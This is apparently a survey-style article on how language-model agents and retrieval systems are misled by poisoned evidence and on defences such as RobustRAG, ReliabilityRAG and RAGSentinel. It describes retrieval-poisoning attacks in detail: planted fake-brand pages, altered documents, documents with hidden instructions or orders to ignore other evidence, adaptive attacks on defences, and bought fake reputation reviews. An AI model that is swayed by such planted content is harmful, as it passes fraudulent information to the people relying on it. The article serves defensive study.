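| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1 | 26.6 | 64.5 | 48.1 |
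| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 37.5 |
| Average | 43 | 29 | 51 | 39 |

Agents endorsed the fake brand in 43% of runs even when the pages made only unsupported claims. Apparent corroboration raised that rate by only eight percentage points on average, but it made agents much worse at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. A separate model scored this recognition from 0 to 2. With the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for unsupported claims to 0.33 for apparently corroborated ones.

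The cautious prompt helped most agents, especially Kimi K3, but did little for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received 120 questions per condition but, judging by the percentages, saw a fake brand in only about 60 of them. The margin of error is therefore around 12 points either way, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

### Checking and changing course

Bi and colleagues also recorded whether agents checked the fake brand, which meant searching for independent information about it and then opening a new page that the attacker hadn't written. The cautious prompt raised the share of runs with such a check from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three versions of the false pages, yet with the cautious prompt, agents endorsed the brand in 38.6% of runs when the claims were corroborated and 28.6% when they were bare. The more polished pages therefore didn't work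 by discouraging checks.

Bi and colleagues conclude that the cautious prompt increases checking but that this checking rarely leads to recovery, in which an agent first accepts the fake brand, then checks it and drops it from the final answer. Their counts suggest, more narrowly, that agents seldom went back to check a brand they had already accepted, but usually dropped it when they did. With the cautious prompt, agents checked a brand after accepting it in only 23 runs, and they recovered in 17 of those.

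Those 23 runs are too few to compare the three versions of the false pages, and only six of them used the standard prompt. The count also misses agents that don't write down their intermediate reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's records contain only tool calls and final answers, so nobody can tell whether it ever accepted a brand and then dropped it.

An invented brand is difficult to refute because honest writers have no reason to deny that it exists. The evidence against it is mostly omissions, such as independent rankings that leave out a supposed market leader. As with omitted telephone numbers, an agent has to know which pages would normally list the product if it were real.

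Bi and colleagues tested two models with and without explicit reasoning before answering, and reasoning helped both. With the standard prompt, it lowered Kimi K3's endorsement rate from 47.8% to 38.1% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. With the cautious prompt, it lowered Kimi K3's rate from 30.1% to 21.3% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.3% to 23.5%.

The same two models also endorsed fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer from the results of a single search. This held even on questions where the model saw a fake brand in both cases. But the models hardly got better at recognizing bad evidence, so they often avoided the fake brand without identifying what was wrong with it.

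Caution made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. The agents also made an average of 1.8 more tool calls per question and used about a quarter more text.

### More false documents, fewer right answers

When an agent searches freely, its searches determine how much false evidence it sees, so the effect of that amount is difficult to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount in *GPE*. They collected 638 real claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life, and gave a model three documents about each, replacing none, one, two or all three with false ones. The model had to pick one of six verdicts, from "true" through "half true" to "false", plus "uncertain".

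The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy when it read the documents and judged the claim in one step.

| Kind of false document | None false (%) | One of three (%) | Two of three (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent misleading text, newly written | 50.2 | 46.2 | 26.3 | 4.2 |
| Text written to produce a chosen wrong verdict | 50.2 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Real documents with decisive facts changed | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
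| Text that orders the reader to ignore other evidence | 50.2 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

GPT-5.4 kept most of its accuracy when one of the three documents was false. It lost much more with two false documents, and with three it usually did worse than random guessing among the six verdicts. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model tested, started at 52.7% and declined similarly. The starting accuracy is low partly because the model had to choose between neighbouring verdicts such as "false" and "mostly false".

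Wang and colleagues also ran three more elaborate fact-checking methods on the same documents. Averaged over both models and all four methods, the altered real documents reduced accuracy the most, to 9.2% when all three documents were false. In GPT-5.4's one-step results, they reduced it the least. The most damaging attack on one system may therefore not be the most damaging on another.

One of these methods, RAFTS, writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then judges between them. With GPT-5.4, altering one real document out of three cut RAFTS's accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, while the one-step judgement still reached 38.7%. This is probably because a single false document can supply the whole argument for one side, however many documents contradict it. Many of the wrong verdicts were close to the correct one, so RAFTS fell less on a score that gives partial credit for neighbouring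 verdicts, from 82.5 to 61.4.

Another method, STEEL, assesses the evidence in several stages. It resisted documents that contained orders, keeping an accuracy of 42.8% when all three did. But its accuracy fell to 6.3% when all three were altered real documents, which require the different skill of detecting a wrong date or dose rather than an order.

### Which errors do the most harm?

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. They varied the kind of error and used documents that a company's own knowledge base might plausibly contain. They built a library of 182,546 documents from the exam questions in MMLU, with one accurate and twelve damaged versions for each question. Five models then answered 700 of the questions, each time with up to five documents of a single kind.

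The table averages the results over three degrees of damage that Yang and colleagues call subtle, moderate and obvious.

| Documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | DeepSeek R1 (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Accurate | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
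| Contradictory statements | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Errors in figures | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Everything mixed together | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

All five models scored about equally well with accurate documents, but their scores differed widely with false ones. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without any documents, but with false ones it fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Opus scored 74.7% with false documents, almost as much as it did with none. Matching its no-document score is about the best a model can do when every document is wrong, because it can then get the right answer only from its own knowledge. Opus also made full use of accurate documents, so it wasn't simply ignoring what it read.

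Llama 3.1 8B got 42.3% right without documents and 94.0% right with off-topic filler, which was supposed to contain nothing useful. The filler must still have revealed many of the answers, so this part of the test is weak evidence of how models handle irrelevant text.

More blatant errors weren't always easier to reject. With contradictory documents, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% when the contradiction was subtle, 41.1% when it was moderate and 56.1% when it was obvious. Three of the other models showed the same pattern less clearly. But a language model produced all three levels from instructions, and no human checked whether the "obvious" contradictions were more noticeable.

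Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the damaged documents, which might affect the two Claude models differently from the others. They also expect that the models saw many of these exam questions in training. Opus could use that knowledge here, but it would have no such knowledge of a new product or an unfamiliar telephone number.

### Why the results differ

The four tests give very different impressions of how much damage false evidence does.

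| Test | Could the model already know the answer? | False material | What the model reads | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | No, the facts are invented | One article, ranked first | Whatever it chooses | GPT-5 falls from 65% to 18% |
| Bi and colleagues | Partly, because only the promoted brands are invented | 770 of about 73,000 pages | Whatever it chooses | Agents endorse a fake brand in 43% to 51% of runs where they see one |
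| Wang and colleagues | Often | One of three documents | All three | GPT-5.4 falls from 50% to 41% |
| Yang and colleagues | Usually | All documents supplied | Up to five | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 100% to 75% |

One false article among thousands did far more damage in Shah and Ozgur's test than one false document in three did in Wang and colleagues' test. Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. A model that already has some idea whether a real claim is true can weigh a false document against what it knows, but a model asked about an invented law has only the documents.

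Which documents the model reads probably matters too. Wang and colleagues always gave the model the two genuine documents, but an agent that searches for itself may stop after the first article. The share of false pages among those it opens then matters more than their share of the whole web. This doesn't explain every error, because GPT-5 sometimes read the true articles and still chose the false figure.

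Opus scored 95% with the mixed library in Yang and colleagues' test, even though damaged versions made up about 79% of what the models retrieved. This is less reassuring than it seems because half of the damaged versions had only wrong figures or filler, which usually left the answer recoverable. If the models retrieved all kinds equally often, only about 40% of the retrieved text supported a wrong answer. The errors also weren't coordinated, unlike the false pages in Bi and colleagues' test.

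In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, agents made no real effort to search more when a false article appeared, and one GPT-5 run made 162 tool calls and still failed to put a series of events in order. Bi and colleagues found that repeated searching made endorsement of fake brands less likely. Both findings can be true, because an agent allowed to search again has a chance to find genuine pages, even if a suspicious page doesn't by itself prompt it to look for them.

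Warnings in the prompt also have uneven effects. Shah and Ozgur's agents failed despite being told to be sceptical, while Bi and colleagues' cautious prompt lowered the average endorsement rate by 12 to 15 percentage points. Bi and colleagues used newer models and a prompt written specifically about poisoning. Either difference could explain the better result, and neither study separates the two.

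The support-line assistant's situation is closest to the two tests in which agents searched freely. It may have no memory of the right number, and a fraudster can publish pages that nobody has contradicted. The assistant needs a numerical confidence for its decision, but only Shah and Ozgur asked their agents for one, and they tested the oldest models. Bi and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the later Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Those two combined reports almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues told them how the reports depended on one another, but nobody has yet published a comparable test of whether they can detect a fabricated page without being told.

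## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A language model that can't recognise a fabricated document can still answer correctly if no single document has much influence on its answer. When a model reads all its documents in one prompt, one false document can change how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this with a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a fixed rule then combines the answers.

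### Voting on separate answers

Suppose the assistant retrieves ten pages, and a fraudster gets two false pages into the results, pushing out the two lowest-ranked honest ones. Of the eight honest pages left, six give the genuine support number, one gives an old number, and one has no number, so the model answers "I don't know" for that page. The two false pages can add at most two votes to any number, which would give the old number three votes or a new false number two. The genuine number wins with six votes whatever the false pages contain.

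The guarantee holds only if the leading answer among the remaining honest pages is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of false pages. If the honest votes split four to two, for example, two false pages are enough to create a tie.

When this condition holds, RobustRAG's certificate guarantees that the answer to a particular question stays correct as long as no more than a stated number of documents are false. The guarantee applies regardless of what the false documents contain, where they rank, or how much the adversary knows about the system. Calculating it requires the honest documents and the correct answer, so developers can certify test questions, but the assistant can't certify its answer to a customer.

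The assistant can make a weaker check on live results. If at most two of the ten pages are fabricated and one number leads by more than two votes, that number must also lead among the genuine pages. It could still be wrong, for example if several genuine pages repeat a number from an outdated directory.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to answer from these keywords alone. For short answers, the default is to keep a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", or in three answers if that is fewer. If all ten documents produce an answer, a false keyword must appear in two answers to be kept. If only five do, one is enough, so a single false document can pass its keyword to the model.

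Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset, with ten retrieved documents per question. With the model Mistral-7B, the keyword method answered 71% correctly when all the documents were clean, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions it was guaranteed to answer correctly, was only 38% against one false document. In actual attacks with one false document, it answered 72% correctly, compared with 5% or 16% for the undefended system, depending on the attack. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. Its certified accuracy fell to zero once five of the ten documents were false, which is about as many pages as Bi and colleagues planted for each fake brand.

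### Keeping the documents that agree

Keywords lose much of what a document contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answer from each document only to choose which documents to trust, then lets the model read those documents together. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. Ten documents have only 45 pairs and 1,024 possible sets, so the system can check them all.

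If two sets are equally large, the system uses search rank as a sign of reliability. For example, if the first- and fourth-ranked pages list one telephone number and the second and third list another, the system picks the set that includes the first-ranked page.

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are false, the chance of choosing any false document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the contradiction detector makes few mistakes and makes them independently. In simulations with ten documents, the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and false documents. Even so, false documents were almost never chosen until there were about three of them. Assuming independent mistakes is optimistic, though, because one adversary's pages can all exploit the same weakness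 in the detector.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained hidden instructions to give a false answer. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Another model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Method | Questions, no attack (%) | Questions, false document first (%) | Questions, false document last (%) | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false document first | Biographies, false document last |
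|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG's scores barely fell, while RobustRAG's fell six points on questions and about twenty on biographies. RobustRAG's loss varies with the test. Xiang and colleagues found no loss on 100 RealtimeQA questions, but on the same questions Shen and colleagues measured 56% for RobustRAG and 64% for an undefended system. Shen and colleagues also used a version of Mistral-7B, but they prepared and graded the material differently.

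### When the adversary controls the rank

Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank because an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have spent more than two decades making the top positions hard to reach. That assumption is reasonable for popular questions but weak when few honest pages compete, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking.

The risk is clearest in ReliabilityRAG's version for long lists of results. It draws 20 samples of two documents each from a list of 50, with each document 10% less likely to be selected than the one ranked above it. It then searches for the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other. Even with a perfect contradiction detector, the guarantee requires each sample to have more than a 50% chance of containing no false document. An adversary can break that condition by holding the top four places, but not by holding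 the bottom 38.

The top document has about a tenth of the total weight. In one of Shen and colleagues' worked examples, false documents with that much weight have at most about a 2% chance of defeating a perfect detector. The measured results were much worse. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, when the false document ranked first, the final selection included it for 61.4% of questions and accuracy was 55.2%. These figures were 12.3% and 69.0% when it ranked 25th, and 0.8% and 71.8% when it ranked last.

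A shortage of useful documents probably explains part of this. On average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for these questions contained the correct answer. The system drops samples that produce no answer, so few remain to counter a false document at the top. The same shortage makes RobustRAG's certificates harder to obtain, because a genuine page without the correct answer doesn't add a vote for it.

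### Looking for outliers

Two newer defences compare documents without asking the main model to answer from each one. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It forms subsets of these embeddings, all of a fixed size, and finds the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The model then answers from a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset.

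The method requires more than half of the subsets to contain no false document. Ten documents form 45 subsets of two. Two false documents leave 28 clean subsets, but three leave only 21, so the method tolerates two. It tolerates four if each subset is a single document, but only one if each subset has three or four documents.

Tan and colleagues' guarantee limits the angle by which false documents can move the combined embedding to three times the radius of a ball enlarged to allow for those documents. If the honest documents are so varied that this radius exceeds 60 degrees, the limit exceeds 180 degrees, the largest possible angle, and the guarantee has no effect. Even a small angle doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Two pages that differ only in one digit of a telephone number probably have almost the same embedding, but the customer needs the correct digit.

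On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, the method was 71% accurate when 20% of the retrieved texts were false, and the attacker's answer appeared only 1% of the time. The 71% reflects both the damage from the attack and any accuracy the defence loses on clean questions. The method is designed to handle false claims, not documents with hidden instructions.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for documents that have an unusual effect on the internal state of a second, openly available model. It records that state for the question alone and again with each document added. It then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. From what remains, it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. It discards documents far from that point and passes the rest to the main model.

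Quan and colleagues prove that this method removes every false document if fewer than half are false and if the false documents are clearly separated from the honest ones in the second model's internal state. They don't claim that every false document meets the second condition. The method also keeps at most half the documents, rounded up, so it discards at least five out of ten even when all ten are honest. This does little harm when the documents repeat each other, but it could remove the only one with the answer. They report accuracy comparable to that of an undefended system.

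| Defence | False documents tolerated out of ten | Main assumption | Reported accuracy | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 1 in the main tests, never 5 | Enough honest documents give the answer separately | 71% on clean RealtimeQA questions, against 69% undefended | 1.16 to 3.65 times the response time |
| ReliabilityRAG | 2 under its theorem | The contradiction detector makes few, independent errors | 66.0% on clean Natural Questions, against 66.6% undefended | 10 separate answers and up to 45 comparisons |
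| PRA-RAG | 1 to 4, depending on subset size | Clean subsets are the majority and lie close together | 71% on MS MARCO with 20% of texts false | Comparisons between subsets, but no extra answers |
| RAGSentinel | 4 | False documents stand apart in a second model's internal state | Comparable to an undefended system | 11 passes through the second model |

The accuracy figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The amount of computation PRA-RAG needs depends heavily on its settings. Using subsets of two from ten documents requires 990 comparisons, while using subsets of five from 20 requires about 120 million, so Tan and colleagues sample the subsets when there are too many.

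All four methods favour the majority, so, like the median, they can discard the only up-to-date page. Removing copies first would help, but text comparison misses reworded copies.

### Questions that need several documents

Suppose a customer asks for the support line of the company that bought Acme. One page names the buyer, and another lists the buyer's number. Neither page alone answers the question, so the model replies "I don't know" to each, and RobustRAG has no answers to count.

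Reading documents in small groups helps only if the right pages end up together. If ten pages are divided at random into groups of two, the two useful pages share a group with probability 1/9. With groups of five, the probability rises to 4/9, but there are only two groups, so one false page can make the vote a tie. In tests, Xiang and colleagues also found that larger groups generally improved accuracy on clean questions but weakened the certificate.

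ReliabilityRAG selects documents based on the answer each one produces alone, then lets the model read the selected documents together. As tested, it removes documents that produce "I don't know", so if the answer depends on combining two pages, it could discard both before the model reads them together. The outlier methods don't need each page to answer the question, but they may filter out a page about a takeover because it looks unlike several pages about telephone support.

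Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately. The assistant would first ask who bought Acme and then search for that company's support line. This makes the vote usable again, but the second search depends on the first answer. If each step is independently right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time.

### Signed and typed evidence

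Provenance, the record of where a report came from, can help when the text doesn't reveal a forgery. A manufacturer can sign its contact page cryptographically, much as Kawada and Kellis suggest for tool output, and publish a key that lets anyone check the signature. Signing lowers c in the earlier formula, the probability that an adversary chose what the page reports. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the page's likelihood ratio rises from 8.1 to 45. But a fraudster can sign a page too, so the assistant also needs to know whose key it is.

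A database can also record how each fact was obtained. In *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) extended the PostgreSQL database system to label each record as measured, derived from other records, or inferred, for example by a language model. When two records conflict, a measured one takes precedence over a derived one, and a derived one over an inferred one, regardless of their stated confidence. The system compares confidence only when the records are of the same type and equally specific.

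Maguluri and colleagues tested this with false inferred records that had a stated confidence of at least 0.95 and honest measured records that had 0.5 to 0.9. A database that keeps the record with the highest stated confidence will choose the false one every time. The typed database beat this rule by 63 percentage points on bookshops' lists of authors and by 92.7 points on yes-or-no labels from online workers. The advantage vanished when they disabled the ranking of types.

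The result assumes that the attacker can't choose the type. In the tests, the database assigned types using signs of a source's past quality, such as a bookshop's number of listings or a worker's score on a separate qualification test. So "measured" meant "from a source with a good record", and the tests don't cover a source that earns a good record and then lies.

Fixed ranking also discards useful information when sources report their confidence honestly, because a measured record with confidence 0.5 outranks an inferred one with confidence 0.99. Two methods that estimate each source's accuracy did better on the workers' labels when there were few fake identities, but they failed when about 20 fake identities backed the same answer. The typed database also scored zero on three tests where the newest fact was the right one, because it keeps the older of two equally ranked records.

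### Reputation that anyone can buy

Authentic records help little if one person can cheaply create many identities. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system in which AI agents register identities and receive feedback on three blockchain networks. The system stops an agent's owner from rating the agent under the same identity, but the owner can open another account.

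| Network | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes (%) | Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing theirs (%) | Median cost of manipulating a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5 | 15.8 | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2 | 77.9 | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6 | 86.8 | $0.0027 |

The flags are based on patterns of coordinated behaviour, so some may be wrong. Even without the flags, the scores are weak evidence because they cost so little to obtain. If a good reputation costs less than a cent, a dishonest agent is almost as likely to have one as an honest agent, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

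Proof of payment is optional in feedback. Even a genuine payment proves only that money moved between two accounts, and one person can own both. The typed database avoided this problem in its tests because its types depended on a history that new identities didn't have.

### Checking through another channel

Reweighting can't add information that the retrieved documents don't contain. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to score documents by how well they help a language model answer correctly despite a misconception in the user's question. The system reorders the documents and declines to answer if the best score is too low. It targets biased questions rather than forged pages, but if every retrieved page gives the same false number, any reordering system can at best abstain.

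A new source can change the probability more if the adversary doesn't control it. In the earlier case, three pages all list a number, and there is a 0.1 probability that one adversary controls all three. Their combined likelihood ratio is 8.7, which gives a probability of 0.90 from even odds, so the assistant should withhold the number. Suppose it can also check the product's printed manual, which is as accurate as an honest page but has only a 0.001 chance of being compromised by a separate adversary. The probability rises to 0.997 if the manual lists the number, so the assistant can give it out, and falls to 0.31 if the manual leaves it out.

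As before, giving out a false number costs $990 and withholding a genuine one costs $10. Without the manual, the assistant withholds the number, at an expected cost of $8.97. Checking the manual lowers the expected cost to $2.59, so the check is worth up to $6.38. Reweighting the three pages is worth nothing unless it changes the decision.

Evidence has to be checked through a channel the adversary doesn't control. If the assistant calls a support number to ask whether it is genuine, a fraudster will say yes, just as a real support line would, so the answer has a likelihood ratio near 1. Following a link from a suspicious page has the same problem, and repeating the search may only find more of the fraudster's pages. Better places to check a support number include the manual, an earlier bill or a contact saved before the question came up.

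Bi and colleagues' agents usually dropped a fake brand after checking it, but they rarely went back to check. A developer could therefore require a check before any high-stakes action instead of letting the model decide whether one is needed.

### Adversaries that adapt

An adversary who knows which defence is in use can attack its assumptions. RobustRAG's certificate holds against such an adversary for the questions it certifies, because it allows the false documents to contain anything. PRA-RAG's bound also holds for any false text, up to a fixed number of documents, but it limits only how far the embedding can move.

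Shen and colleagues tested only one adaptive attack on ReliabilityRAG's contradiction detector, and on only one model. The false documents hedged between the true and false answers. When the false document was ranked first, the final selection included it for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall (57.8%, compared with 55.2%), because the hedged documents were less persuasive.

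Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel remained effective against three adaptive attacks by adversaries who knew its full procedure but couldn't query the second model. Real attackers may not face that restriction, because the second model can be any public one and they could test pages on several. The defence works with different second models, so an attack developed on one might also work against another.

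Maguluri and colleagues found that an early version of their database let a user relabel an inferred record as measured. They closed that route and others, but the owner of the database table can still bypass the rules. The ERC-8004 reputation system has faced real adversaries since its launch and hasn't stopped them from posting fake reviews.

When there are one or two false pages among many useful ones, the support-line assistant can use RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG keeps more detail and works best when the false pages rank low. RobustRAG is safer if a fraudster can get pages to the top of a long list of results, because it doesn't give top-ranked pages extra weight. Typed records protect against false claims of high confidence, provided that someone other than the writer assigns the types. If one fraudster wrote most of the pages that list the number, voting and filtering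 will favour the false answer, and the assistant has to check the number through another channel or withhold it.

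## Is the final confidence still calibrated?

A system can combine calibrated reports and still give an uncalibrated answer. Averaging makes the result too cautious, and multiplying odds makes it too confident if the reports come from the same source. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time about whether a telephone number is genuine, and half the numbers are genuine. On half the questions, the second model copies the first model's answer, but the assistant treats their answers as independent. When both models classify a number as genuine, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or 94% confidence, but only 86% of such numbers are genuine.

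A builder can correct a miscalibrated final confidence without finding the cause. This requires comparing the system's final confidence with what turned out to be true on held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that weren't used to set the weights.

### Correcting the final number

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, adjusts the confidence with two numbers:

corrected log-odds = w × stated log-odds + b

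The builder chooses the w and b that make the held-out outcomes most probable. A w below 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and b shifts them all up or down. The discount that Elahi and colleagues fitted to debates between models is the same correction with b set to zero.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. It replaces each stated confidence with the share of held-out cases at that level that were true, and merges neighbouring levels when the higher level has the lower share.

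Suppose the assistant has stated four levels of confidence, with 100 held-out numbers at each.

| Stated confidence | Genuine numbers out of 100 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 68 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The best fit for Platt scaling is w = 0.44 and b = 0.07. Isotonic regression merges the two middle levels because the second did slightly worse than the first, a difference that may be due to chance. Isotonic regression follows the data more closely than Platt scaling does, so it needs more data. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with two others on the confidence of language models, and Platt scaling gave the most consistent improvement.

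The assistant must be at least 0.99 confident before it gives out a number, but recalibration lowers its original 0.99 to about 0.89. To reach the threshold after Platt scaling, its original odds would have to be about 30,000 to 1, far outside the range the builder tested. Neither method can move a less confident case above a more confident one, so neither makes the assistant better at telling genuine numbers from false ones.

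### When the share of forgeries changes

The builder fitted this correction on honest evidence. Suppose fraudsters then start planting pages for false numbers, and the assistant states 0.99 for those numbers too. If the planted numbers are a fifth of all those given 0.99, only 72% of the numbers at that level are genuine, instead of 90%.

The builder could refit the correction on the new mixture and get 0.72, but that figure would be right only for the share of forgeries in that mixture. It would be too low if the fraudsters stopped, and far too high if they came to supply half the cases, when only 45% would be genuine. The correction also can't separate honest cases from forged ones, because its only input is the stated confidence, which is the same for both.

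In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far calibration can fall in four fast decision models: TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, and Microsoft Decision-1. These models take a description of a situation and a list of permitted actions, then return one action with a probability, without first writing out any reasoning. Developers use them to control web browsers at high speed. TypeSafe AI trained Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities.

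Each of the 1,440 tasks required a simple calculation or comparison using figures on a web page, and the model answered by choosing a button. The page always contained everything the model needed. In the poisoned versions, an outsider's comment on the page either gave a wrong result or misstated what the figures meant.

| Model | Calibration error, clean (%) | With a false result (%) | With a false account of the figures (%) |
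|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 2.2 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3 | 46.9 | 38.6 |

When the comment misdescribed the figures, Jev 1.13 was right in only 36.6% of tasks, but its mean confidence was 76.0%. Jev 1.14 and Luna Decisions have the two small calibration errors in the table, for different reasons. Jev 1.14 still got 80.5% of tasks right when it was given false results. Luna Decisions got only 45.0% right when the comment misdescribed the figures, but its mean confidence also fell, to 54.8%.

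Raising the confidence threshold didn't reliably remove the errors. On clean pages, Jev 1.13 gave 1,251 answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 0.7% of them were wrong. On pages poisoned with a false account of the figures, 700 answers reached that threshold, and 83.7% of them were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 left 350 of those 700 answers, of which 90.6% were wrong. The more confident answers on poisoned pages were therefore less accurate, and no correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can fix that.

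An average error rate would hide the problem. If 5% of pages carried such a comment, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would cut Jev 1.13's overall error rate from 3.1% to 1.7%, but poisoned pages would cause 89% of the remaining errors.

Telling the models to ignore all outside information nearly restored Jev 1.13's calibration, with an error of 2.2% when the comment misdescribed the figures. Luna Decisions still had an error of 34.8% when the comment stated a false result. The support-line assistant couldn't follow that instruction, because outside pages are its evidence. When told to weigh outside claims against the page's own records, three of the four models were misled by false accounts of the figures more often than before.

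A little reasoning helped much more. On 48 of the tasks, GPT-6 Luna, which shares a base model with Luna Decisions, answered 95.8% of the poisoned versions correctly after writing an average of fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, compared with 38.5% for Luna Decisions. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-6 Luna got 68.8% right with reasoning switched off.

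### A rating that no longer separates right from wrong

Models that write full answers can have the same problem. In Shah and Ozgur's test, the agents that read one false article stayed confident as their accuracy fell. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, measured this in more detail. LightRAG is an open-source system that answers questions from retrieved passages and from a graph of facts it extracts from documents. The thesis used it to answer 150 questions about British building rules, three times each, and asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

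With clean documents, the model gave its top confidence rating to 95% of its answers, and 91.4% of those were right. With five false passages added for each targeted question, it still gave the top rating to 75%, but only 61.6% of those were right. Discrimination, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.65 to 0.49, no better than chance. Calibration error rose from 0.104 to 0.309.

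The false passages targeted only half of the questions. If answers to the other half stayed as accurate as they were without false passages and received half of the top ratings, about a third of the top-rated answers to targeted questions were right. The study covers one system and one model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

Most calibration methods hold the evidence for each question fixed, but an assistant that searches the web sees more evidence after every step. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) calls the question plus the evidence available so far an "evidence state". A model has evidence-state calibration if its confidence before answering matches its chance of answering correctly from that state, and if both change by the same amount when the evidence changes.

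Ordinary calibration doesn't ensure that confidence changes with the evidence. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time without a decisive page and 90% of the time with it, and both states are equally common. A constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it is 0.4 too high without the page and 0.4 too low with it, so it doesn't indicate when the model should keep looking.

The training method SuffiCE takes each problem and builds several states from different subsets of its evidence. The model answers ten times from each state. It then chooses between answering now and seeking more information, and fine-tuning adjusts the model until the probability it gives to answering matches the share of its ten answers that were correct for that state.

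SuffiCE was tested with four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. It cut the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same probability before training, and by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. It also improved discrimination, which Platt scaling can't do, by up to 0.16.

Some MuSiQue questions need three paragraphs in sequence. With only the first two, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 6% of the time, and its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. After training, its confidence no longer rose with each extra paragraph but stayed low until the model had the one that settled the question.

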